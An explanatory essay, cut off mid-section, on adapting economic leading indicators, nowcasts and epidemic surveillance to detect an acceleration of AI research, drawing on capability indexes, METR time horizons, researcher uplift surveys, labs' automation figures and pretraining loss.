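# Leading indicators, nowcasting and epidemic surveillance as tools for detecting an acceleration of AI research

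## Background: early warning and the pace of AI progress

Leading indicators, nowcasts and epidemic surveillance are methods for judging, from late and incomplete data, whether a recession or an outbreak has begun. Economists and epidemiologists developed them because complete data tend to arrive after the best time to act. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, announced in December 2008 that one had started in December 2007. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had already failed by then. Outbreak data are also late, because an infected person takes days to fall ill and more days to see a doctor, and the laboratory and the health department add further days. The infection continues to spread during this delay.

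AI progress poses a similar difficulty. AI companies now use their own systems to help develop new ones, which may make AI improve faster. Outsiders see the result only after a company has released a model and someone has tested it, which can be months after the research sped up. If the pace doubled, safety testers and governments would have half the time they had planned on between one level of capability and the next, and they would find out late.

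### The vocabulary of early warning

A warning system starts from a reference series, the quantity whose change it should detect. This is output for a recession, infections for an epidemic, and some measure of capability for AI. Indicators are called leading, coincident or lagging depending on whether they tend to move before, with or after the reference series. If the reference series is a restaurant's takings, bookings for the coming weeks are a leading indicator and the number of occupied tables is a coincident one. The restaurant's tax bill is a lagging indicator because it falls well after takings do, so it can confirm a warning but not provide one.

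A nowcast is an estimate of the present value of something whose complete figure is not yet available. For example, a restaurant owner can estimate the day's takings from the number of meals served, before anyone has counted the till. An estimate of next Saturday's takings would be a forecast.

Lead time is how far ahead of another named signal an indicator gives its warning. If bookings drop two weeks before takings do, bookings have a lead time of two weeks over takings. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm that reports it, such as the minute between a pan catching fire and a smoke detector going off. The two are easy to confuse, but a signal with a lead time of three weeks over the official statistics may still come a month after the event.

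A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing has changed, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, and the false alarm rate is how often this happens. A more sensitive detector will catch a real fire sooner but will also raise more false alarms, so whoever designs an alarm has to decide how many to accept.

### What counts as an acceleration

Acceleration here means a lasting rise in the rate of AI progress, which appears as a steeper slope on a graph of capability against time. A surprisingly high score is not enough to establish acceleration, as the invented scores below illustrate. The scores in all three columns initially grow by 6 points a year, but two columns depart from that trend after month 12.

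| Month | Steady growth | One-off jump | Lasting doubling of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 12 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 18 | 109 | 115 | 112 |
| 24 | 112 | 118 | 118 |
| 30 | 115 | 121 | 124 |
| 36 | 118 | 124 | 130 |

At month 18, the one-off jump looks like the bigger event. The jump and the doubled slope give the same score at month 24, and the doubled slope gives a higher one from month 30. An observer who had only the latest score could not have ranked the two correctly until a year and a half after the change.

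The speed multiple is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated baseline period, so the doubled slope has a speed multiple of 12/6 = 2. This measure is misleading for the one-off jump. The score rises by 9 points between months 12 and 18, which is a rate of 18 points a year and a speed multiple of 3, but half a year later the multiple is back at 1.

Real data can contain a jump and a steeper slope at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines what happened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. These models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. On three of four measures, a sudden rise in level plus a trend roughly two to three times as steep described the data best. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its capability index, compared with 6 for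 the best non-reasoning models, a speed multiple of about 2.3. The two fitted lines are also nearly 5 points apart at the changeover, which equals about nine months of growth at the old pace.

The speed multiple depends on the baseline year. A developer whose models gained 14 points in 2026 has a multiple of 2.3 against 2023 and of 1 against 2025. People who disagree about whether AI is "accelerating" may have different baselines in mind.

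### How automated research could raise the pace

AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, could cause a lasting increase in the rate of AI progress. Better AI would do more of the research, which would in turn produce better AI. In some economic models, this feedback loop compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

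Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead the requirement grows only by half each time, from two papers to three to four and a half, the waits shrink from 2 months to 1.5 to about 1.1, and progress speeds up on the same chips.

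The tipping point lies where each doubling takes exactly twice the work of the last. Forethought expresses this as a ratio, r, the number of times software doubles in capacity for each doubling of the total research effort behind it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because diminishing returns then outweigh the feedback loop. The most directly relevant estimate, from image-recognition software, is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 that allows either outcome. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one, so it is weak support for a confident prediction.

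Besides diminishing returns, AI progress is limited by the chips needed for experiments and by the time it takes to train a new model, which can be months. Forethought considers both obstacles real but thinks developers could work around them, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. Tasks that AI cannot yet do are another limit. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't change the other half, the whole job still takes 55% of the time it used to. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a human researcher's effective work, is then about 1.8. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

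Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, point out that faster inputs to research do not guarantee faster output. If improvements keep getting harder to find, companies may need more automation every year just to maintain the present pace. A company could therefore hand most of its coding to AI without AI capabilities improving any faster. The share of automated work might serve as a leading indicator, but it does not measure how fast capabilities are improving.

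AI research could speed up substantially well before AI can do all of it. METR (2026) raised this point in its review of the research-automation section of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, objecting that the company's argument had missed this possibility. A warning system triggered only by full automation would therefore respond too late.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a scale that stays useful for years. A single benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks, rarely lasts that long because strong models soon reach the top score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one score per model.

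The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory gives the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its slope, which sets how sharply the question separates pupils just below its difficulty from those just above it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The ECI replaces the pupil with an AI model and the question with an entire benchmark, so P becomes the model's expected score on that benchmark.

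Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems. For a model with an ECI of 150, a(θ − b) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97, so the model should score about σ(0.97) ≈ 72%, compared with about 59% on WeirdML. A weaker model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI thus separates models near its difficulty level well but others poorly, while WeirdML separates models less sharply over a wider range.

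Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, which works because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimates used no release dates or figures for computing power, so when the best models fall along a straight line over time, the method did not build in that trend. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only comparisons between models or between slopes are meaningful. Every new result enters the same joint estimate, so an old model's score can shift slightly long after its release.

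Anthropic publishes its own version, the AECI, which uses the same method but adds results from the company's internal benchmarks, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. It covers some 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes on the company's documentation in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score and an ECI score for the same model are not directly comparable. The AECI uses more tests and includes models the public has never used, but outsiders cannot recompute it.

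A single overall score leaves out a lot. Ho and colleagues note that theirs does not account for price or speed, and that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also found that some models specialise. Claude models, for example, did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that mixes text and images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index from benchmarks in one field at a time, and models' scores change depending on which benchmarks are used.

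In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures of AI progress, the three that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. The fourth, based on WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Only about a year of earlier WeirdML data was available for comparison, so this is weak evidence against a speed-up. Still, it leaves open whether the 2024 speed-up extended much beyond code and mathematics.

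### The time horizon

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They then gave the tasks to AI models and worked out how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to a 2026 interview with co-author David Rein on the podcast AXRP. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, not that it can work for nearly five hours.

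A 50% success rate is too low for most purposes, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both horizons come from the same fitted curve. The 80% horizon is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about twelve hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

Horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight in successive years. Progress seems to be accelerating because the gain in hours doubles each year, but the growth rate is steady at one doubling a year. On the logarithmic scale, an acceleration means a shorter doubling time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* interprets the January 2026 update of the test as showing a doubling time closer to three and a half months for recent models,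 a speed multiple of 2.

Tracking only the headline 50% horizon, though, could suggest an acceleration that the stricter 80% horizon does not support. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% series seems to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025, while the 50% series kept climbing steeply. One reader reported that some METR staff attributed part of the recent 50% figures to measurement noise.

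The tasks come from software engineering, where success is easy to define, and have little to do with deciding which research question deserves a year's work. Very long tasks are also scarce. According to Metavert, the January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still a small sample for estimating a twelve-hour horizon.

The two measures roughly agree. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every four months, which is close to the figure for recent models. But both measures draw heavily on code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

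Gregory Lewis raises a deeper objection in *General capability* (2026). Saying that progress is twice as fast requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, and Lewis argues that the ECI is not such a scale because its intervals follow from modelling assumptions. IQ scores have a similar problem, since the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Benchmarks are also partly a product of the models they measure. The objection is a good reason not to read a speed multiple of 2.3 as "AI is getting smarter 2.3 times as fast". It matters less for an alarm, which only needs a scale stable enough for a change in behaviour to stand out.

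### Whose frontier?

"The frontier" can mean several things. A data series could track the best public model from any developer, the best public model from one developer, or the best model in existence, including unreleased models. An average over all releases would differ from all three, because developers keep releasing small, cheap models. For example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scores below o3, which was over a year old by then.

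Anthropic's best public score from Epoch AI rose from 149.97 to 162.48 between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, a rate of about 23 points a year. The best score from any developer rose from 153.06 to 162.48 over the same period, a rate of about 17 points a year. Relative to the baseline of 14 points a year, the speed multiple is 1.7 for Anthropic and 1.2 for the industry. Anthropic's rate was higher partly because it was catching up. A shorter window exaggerates this effect. In the last twelve days of the period, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public score rose by 4.75 points and the industry's by 0.77. Each score has a margin of error of around 3 points either way.

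Release habits also distort measurements of AI progress. If an analyst counts each release as a data point, a company that ships small updates every month will seem to improve faster than one that ships twice a year. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One kept only releases that set a record, another kept only the main numbered models of three large developers, and the other two converted the records into daily values.

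No such treatment can account for models that nobody outside the company has tested. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest named model, and did not intend to release it. Such a model enters a public series late or never, yet the feedback loop, if there is one, depends on whatever models a company's own researchers can use. Public and internal measures had already differed for an early version of Mythos. Outside estimates placed it on the existing trend of the public ECI, as Todd reports, while on Anthropic's own index it was well above the company's earlier trend.

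The right reference series for judging whether AI research is speeding up is the performance of the best internal model, which outsiders mostly cannot see. In practice, they can track the best public model from any developer instead. Public models lag internal ones by an unknown and probably changing amount of time, so a real acceleration can look like a slowdown if a company holds its models back for longer.

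### Who has asked for a warning system

Sarma and colleagues make the clearest request for early warning in their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They list the lack of "real-time indicators that would provide early warning of rapid capability gains" among the field's gaps, and argue that annual assessments would be too slow if such gains came in the late 2020s. They would prefer an approach closer to quantitative finance, with many imperfect signals tracked continuously and analysts adjusting the result by judgement. The signals they suggest include time horizons, results on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

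Forethought also recommends monitoring for early signs of runaway software progress. METR notes that AI developers have named research automation as a capability to watch, and it has since published an independent assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026.

AI companies hold the most useful data: how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how often they fail, and what share of the code they write. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record these in a standard format that they could later share with regulators. They acknowledge that a company might refuse to go first because the figures could help competitors or attract regulation. Without cooperation from companies, outsiders would have to infer the degree of automation from indirect signs, which would probably be far less reliable, according to the review.

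## Choosing leading indicators: what business-cycle indexes teach

To track many signals at once, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, one must first choose which to track. Economists took up that problem in 1937, when the American economy fell back into recession and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) for signs that would show when the slump was about to end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns replied with *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938).

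Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compared the months in which each of 487 economic series had turned upwards with the dates on which past recessions had ended. They kept 71 series with fairly consistent timing and recommended 21 of them as the most trustworthy.

A consistent lead mattered more than a long average lead. Suppose one series turned 5, 4, 6 and 5 months before four recoveries, and another turned 14 months before the first, 3 months after the second, 8 months before the third and 1 month before the fourth. Both led by five months on average, but only the first would help someone who had to act on it.

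The method depends on having agreed dates. In the United States, a committee of NBER economists now supplies them. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it weighs depth, spread and duration against one another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread. The committee has no fixed formula and prefers to wait until later data are unlikely to change its decision. It took a year to announce the December 2007 date, and 20 months to announce that the previous recession had ended in November 2001. Its dates therefore come too late to serve as warnings, but economists can use them to check whether an indicator's warnings were correct.

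### Building a composite index

Different indicators fail in different recessions, so economists combine them. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes the best-known American composite, the Leading Economic Index. Its ten components include factory working hours, new claims for unemployment benefit, building permits, share prices and consumers' expectations.

The calculation begins with each component's change over the month. The Conference Board uses a symmetric percentage change,

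r = 200 × (new − old) / (new + old),

so that a rise from 100 to 110 and a fall back to 100 cancel exactly. For components that are already percentages, such as interest rates, it takes the plain difference. A series that rises when the economy weakens, such as benefit claims, enters with its sign reversed.

The next step weights each change inversely to the component's usual volatility. If s is the standard deviation of a component's monthly changes, its weight is 1/s divided by the sum of 1/s over all components. The change in the index is the sum of the weighted changes. The following example uses invented figures for an index of three components.

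| Component | Last month | This month | Change (%) | Standard deviation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits (thousands) | 1,500 | 1,440 | −4.08 | 5.0 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Factory working week (hours) | 40.0 | 39.8 | −0.50 | 0.5 | 0.82 | −0.41 |
| Share prices | 5,000 | 5,100 | +1.98 | 4.0 | 0.10 | +0.20 |

The contributions sum to −0.54, which lowers the index from 100 to 99.46. Cutting twelve minutes from the working week lowers the index more than a 4% fall in building permits does, because the working week rarely changes much. The weights depend only on how steady each component usually is. A steady series unrelated to recessions would also get a large weight, so the formula cannot correct for a poor choice of components.

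A composite can also fall because of one very bad component. To guard against this, the Conference Board calculates a diffusion index, which measures how widely a change has spread. Each component scores 1 if it rises, 0.5 if it barely changes and 0 if it falls, and the index is the average score times 100. In the example above, one component of three rose, so the diffusion index is 33.

The Conference Board's recession signal requires the composite index to have fallen over six months at an annual rate of more than about 4%, and the diffusion index over the same six months to be at 50 or below. The first condition tests depth, the second tests diffusion, and the six-month window tests duration. One bad month is unlikely to trigger the signal, but detection takes longer.

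### The yield curve

The main alternative to the composite is a single number, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. Economists call the pattern of rates across loan lengths the yield curve. Lenders usually want more interest to lend for ten years than for three months, so the gap is usually positive. The curve inverts, meaning the gap turns negative, when the central bank raises short-term rates to slow the economy, or when investors expect a weak economy and rate cuts and so accept a lower rate on long-term bonds.

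Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin (1996), in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, turned the gap into a probability of recession a year ahead. Their figures correspond to roughly

P(recession) = Φ(−0.66 − 0.81 × spread),

where the spread is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate in percentage points, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A spread of +1.21 gives 5%, −0.82 gives 50% and −2.40 gives 90%.

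The yield curve is available daily and needs no revision, and nobody can fake it without moving the bond market. It inverted before each of the eight American recessions from 1969 to 2020 and gave only one clear false alarm before 2022, in the 1960s, though eight recessions are a small sample.

### False signals and flattering histories

Both tools then gave false alarms at the same time. The Leading Economic Index fell almost continuously for about two years from early 2022. The Conference Board forecast a recession that year and withdrew the signal only in February 2024. The three-month version of the yield curve inverted in late 2022 and stayed inverted for most of the next two years. At one point in 2023, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's yield-curve model put the chance of a recession within a year at about 70%. No recession followed, and the economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023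 and 2024. The Sahm rule, which is based on rising unemployment, also gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024.

One common explanation for the index's failure is that its components lean towards manufacturing. After the pandemic, households shifted their spending from goods back to services, so factories slowed while the rest of the economy grew. The yield curve may have failed because investors expected interest rates to fall with inflation, without expecting a recession. The agreement between the two was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the index includes an interest-rate spread and both were reacting to the same rise in interest rates.

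The index's earlier record was already weaker than it looked. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch (1991) forecast industrial production month by month using the figures forecasters had at the time, then compared the results with forecasts from the revised index. The index was much less useful with the original figures. Ordinary data revisions were part of the reason, but the index's keepers had also changed its components and weights over the years, partly in response to its failures. The revised history therefore included indicators chosen with knowledge of the recessions they were supposed to predict.

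### Measurement without theory

Tjalling Koopmans attacked the whole approach in *Measurement Without Theory* (1947), a review of a later book by Burns and Mitchell. Koopmans compared their work to Kepler's description of how the planets move, and wanted something closer to Newton's explanation of why they move that way. Without a theory of how households and firms behave, Koopmans argued, a researcher has no good reason to measure one thing rather than another, and can't know whether a past pattern will survive a change in policy or in the structure of the economy.

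Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 that economists did not yet have a theory good enough for deciding what to measure, and that exploring the data was how they would find out what a theory needed to explain. Alan Auerbach offered a more practical defence in 1982, finding that the index helped to predict industrial production and unemployment. There are also economic reasons for including particular components. Employers, for example, tend to cut overtime before they cut staff because overtime is easier to restore, which is a reason to expect working hours to lead the business cycle.

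The false signals of 2022 to 2024 support Koopmans's argument. Patterns that had held for decades failed when the mix of spending and the source of inflation changed. Vining's point still applies to new subjects, where waiting for a complete theory would mean measuring nothing. A sensible compromise is to require a causal explanation for every indicator and to trust the indicator less whenever the conditions behind that explanation change.

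### Candidates for AI research

AI has had roughly one dated acceleration, which is too few for Mitchell and Burns's method, and analysts disagree about when it happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on the ECI to April 2024, and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. No indicator can show a consistent lead over a single event, so the case for an AI indicator has to rest more on causal reasoning than the case for a recession indicator does. That makes Koopmans's complaint harder to answer.

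In *Indicators of Business Expansions and Contractions* (1967), Geoffrey Moore and Julius Shiskin scored candidate indicators on economic significance, statistical quality, timing, agreement with past cycles, smoothness and promptness. A similar scoring system for AI has to drop agreement with past cycles. It also has to add resistance to gaming, because the companies that hold most of the data have products to sell and regulators to worry about.

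*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of candidates, with 14 metrics covering how much of AI research AI does, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper recommends using several metrics together, since no single one is likely to track automation perfectly and one can make up for another's weaknesses. The table below takes several of these metrics and adds five from elsewhere: the AI-led share of research, code output, pretraining loss, revenue and economic output. The expected timing is relative to public measures of AI capability and is based on causal reasoning, because none of these series has a track record.

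| Candidate | Causal story | Expected timing | Publication delay | Who holds the data | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | Models that can do research tasks will soon be doing them | Leads by months | Weeks after a release, longer for internal models | Evaluators and companies | Moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers notice the help before better models appear | Leads by months | Weeks to months | Companies | Easy |
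| AI-led share of research | Delegated work frees people and allows more projects | Leads by months | Weeks, if published | Companies | Moderate to easy |
| Code output | More code allows more experiments | Leads weakly | Weeks to months | Companies | Very easy |
| Capital share of research spending | Companies buy compute in place of labour | Leads or coincides | Months to a year | Companies | Hard if audited |
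| Researcher headcount | Automation reduces the need for staff | Lags | Months | Companies, partly public | Moderate |
| Internal use of compute | Agents use chips before their work pays off | Leads by months | Months, if published | Companies | Hard if audited |
| Pretraining loss | The base model exists before the finished product | Leads by months | Months, if published | Companies | Moderate |
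| Revenue | Customers pay more for better models | Coincides or lags | Weeks to a quarter | Companies and investors | Hard |
| Economic output | Better AI raises productivity across the economy | Lags by years | Months, then revisions | Statistical agencies | Very hard |

Nearly all the series in the table that should move early belong to the companies, while outsiders can most easily check the ones that move late.

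### Research evaluations

Evaluations give AI systems tasks from AI research, such as replicating a published paper or choosing which of two ideas to test. Chan and colleagues describe them as a leading indicator of the potential for automation, and rate them highly feasible because companies already report many such results. But like the time horizon, existing tests mostly focus on software engineering. Real research involves longer projects and slower feedback, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how far off it is.

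Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, acknowledges that models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set of tasks used to measure the time horizon. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which indicates that the problem has continued. Scores flatten as models approach the top of a test, so an early-warning system that relies on them could show a slowdown during an acceleration, just when a warning matters most.

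A more informative design compares people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If the teams do best, people still add something, but they may not if AI alone does as well. Chan and colleagues consider this design only moderately feasible because it needs skilled participants and careful rules for how the teams work. People also vary more than software does, which makes it hard to compare results from year to year.

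### What researchers report about themselves

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is far cheaper, but METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to be cautious about their answers. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it, an error of roughly 40 percentage points.

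The slowdown result is out of date. In a follow-up, METR found that newer models do make developers materially faster, but that the trial design had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The remaining tasks were those where AI helped least, so the raw data probably understated the benefit. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

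METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and separated two ideas that earlier surveys had mixed. It defined speed as how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value as how much more useful the person's total work has become. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days on something that was barely worth doing. The median answer for speed was 3x, while the median for value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. An earlier survey by Anthropic suggests the same gap, since 27% of the work its employees did with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

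Even the lower value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know the 2025 result well, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined the seven respondents who reported gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public output for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

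A constant bias in reported uplift would do little harm to an alarm. If researchers always reported 1.5 times their true uplift, a rise from 1.2x to 1.6x would appear as a rise from 1.8x to 2.4x, the same proportional increase. The danger is that the bias or the survey changes over time, and Anthropic's published figures come from surveys that differed. Todd reports a median of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos soon afterwards. METR notes that the Opus survey had fewer than 20 respondents, while the Mythos figure came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. Because the sample and the type of average both changed, the apparent doubling is weak evidence of any change in uplift. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6x.

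METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the individuals themselves. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Repeated surveys would help an early-warning system most, because each person's tendency to exaggerate would partly cancel out when analysts compare their answers over time.

### The laboratories' automation figures

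Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to publish direct measures of automation. By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at or above the level of collaboration with AI.

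Claude models supplied both the evidence and the ratings, so a shared blind spot could affect the whole measure. If the February figure uses the task list from July, it also leaves out any work that had disappeared by then.

A jump from under 1% to 26% may also reflect steady progress rather than an acceleration. Suppose every task has an automation score, the scores form a bell curve, and AI leads a task once its score passes a certain line. If all the scores rise by the same amount every six months, the share above the line can go from 0.002% to 0.8%, then to 26%, then to 87%. The share surges, even though the scores rise at a constant pace, because the middle of the curve, where most tasks are, is crossing the line. A better alarm would use the whole distribution of scores, or at least convert the share into a distance along the curve before looking for a change in pace.

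OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how often the company's agents complete tasks from researchers unaided. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 23% in March and 46% in October. Success rates vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

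Fixing the length of the task makes the two OpenAI figures easier to compare, but researchers still choose which tasks to delegate. The completion rate understates progress if they hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which jobs agents fail at and stop delegating them. Re-running a fixed set of past tasks with each new model would let OpenAI separate the agents' improvement from changes in what researchers delegate.

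Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that code per engineer at Anthropic had risen eightfold, with Claude writing over 90% of the code, but that the gain in real productivity was unclear. By the third quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Earlier that year, the staff polls at Anthropic had put researcher uplift at 2x to 4x, which is probably an overestimate. An indicator that can rise 45-fold while the work speeds up by a small fraction of that would raise the alarm constantly.

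A measure of agents' running time has a similar flaw. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that this counts runtime rather than discoveries or successful experiments, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed task adds as much as one that succeeds. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI itself warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with measures like these, because research has many other bottlenecks.

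### Spending, staff and chips

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. It should rise as companies replace labour with machines, but it can rise for other reasons too. A company that spends $900 million on compute and $100 million on researchers has a capital share of 90%. If the price of chips rises by 30% and nothing else changes, the share goes up to 92%. Todd reports that compute prices did rise by about that much over four months in early 2026. A single enormous training run would also raise the share.

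Headcount is even harder to interpret. A fall in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but a company whose researchers have become more productive might hire more of them, because each one now earns the company more. Headcount could therefore rise early in an acceleration and fall only later. It is more useful for judging whether enough people remain to oversee the work, which is another use Chan and colleagues have in mind for it.

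The causal link is clearer for how a company divides its compute. If agents do more of the research, a larger share of chips should be running existing models for internal use rather than training new models or serving customers. Agents need these chips before their discoveries reach a finished model, so the shift should come early. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has begun to publish its own allocation and argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The main obstacle is classifying how chips are used. When an agent trains a small model as an experiment, someone has to decide whether those chips count as automated research or as ordinary training.

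### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more technical indicator in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

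Pachocki wants developers to compare perplexity and use it to set "common limits" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Each company would promise not to go past a given level until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity history, although he acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

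The history covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

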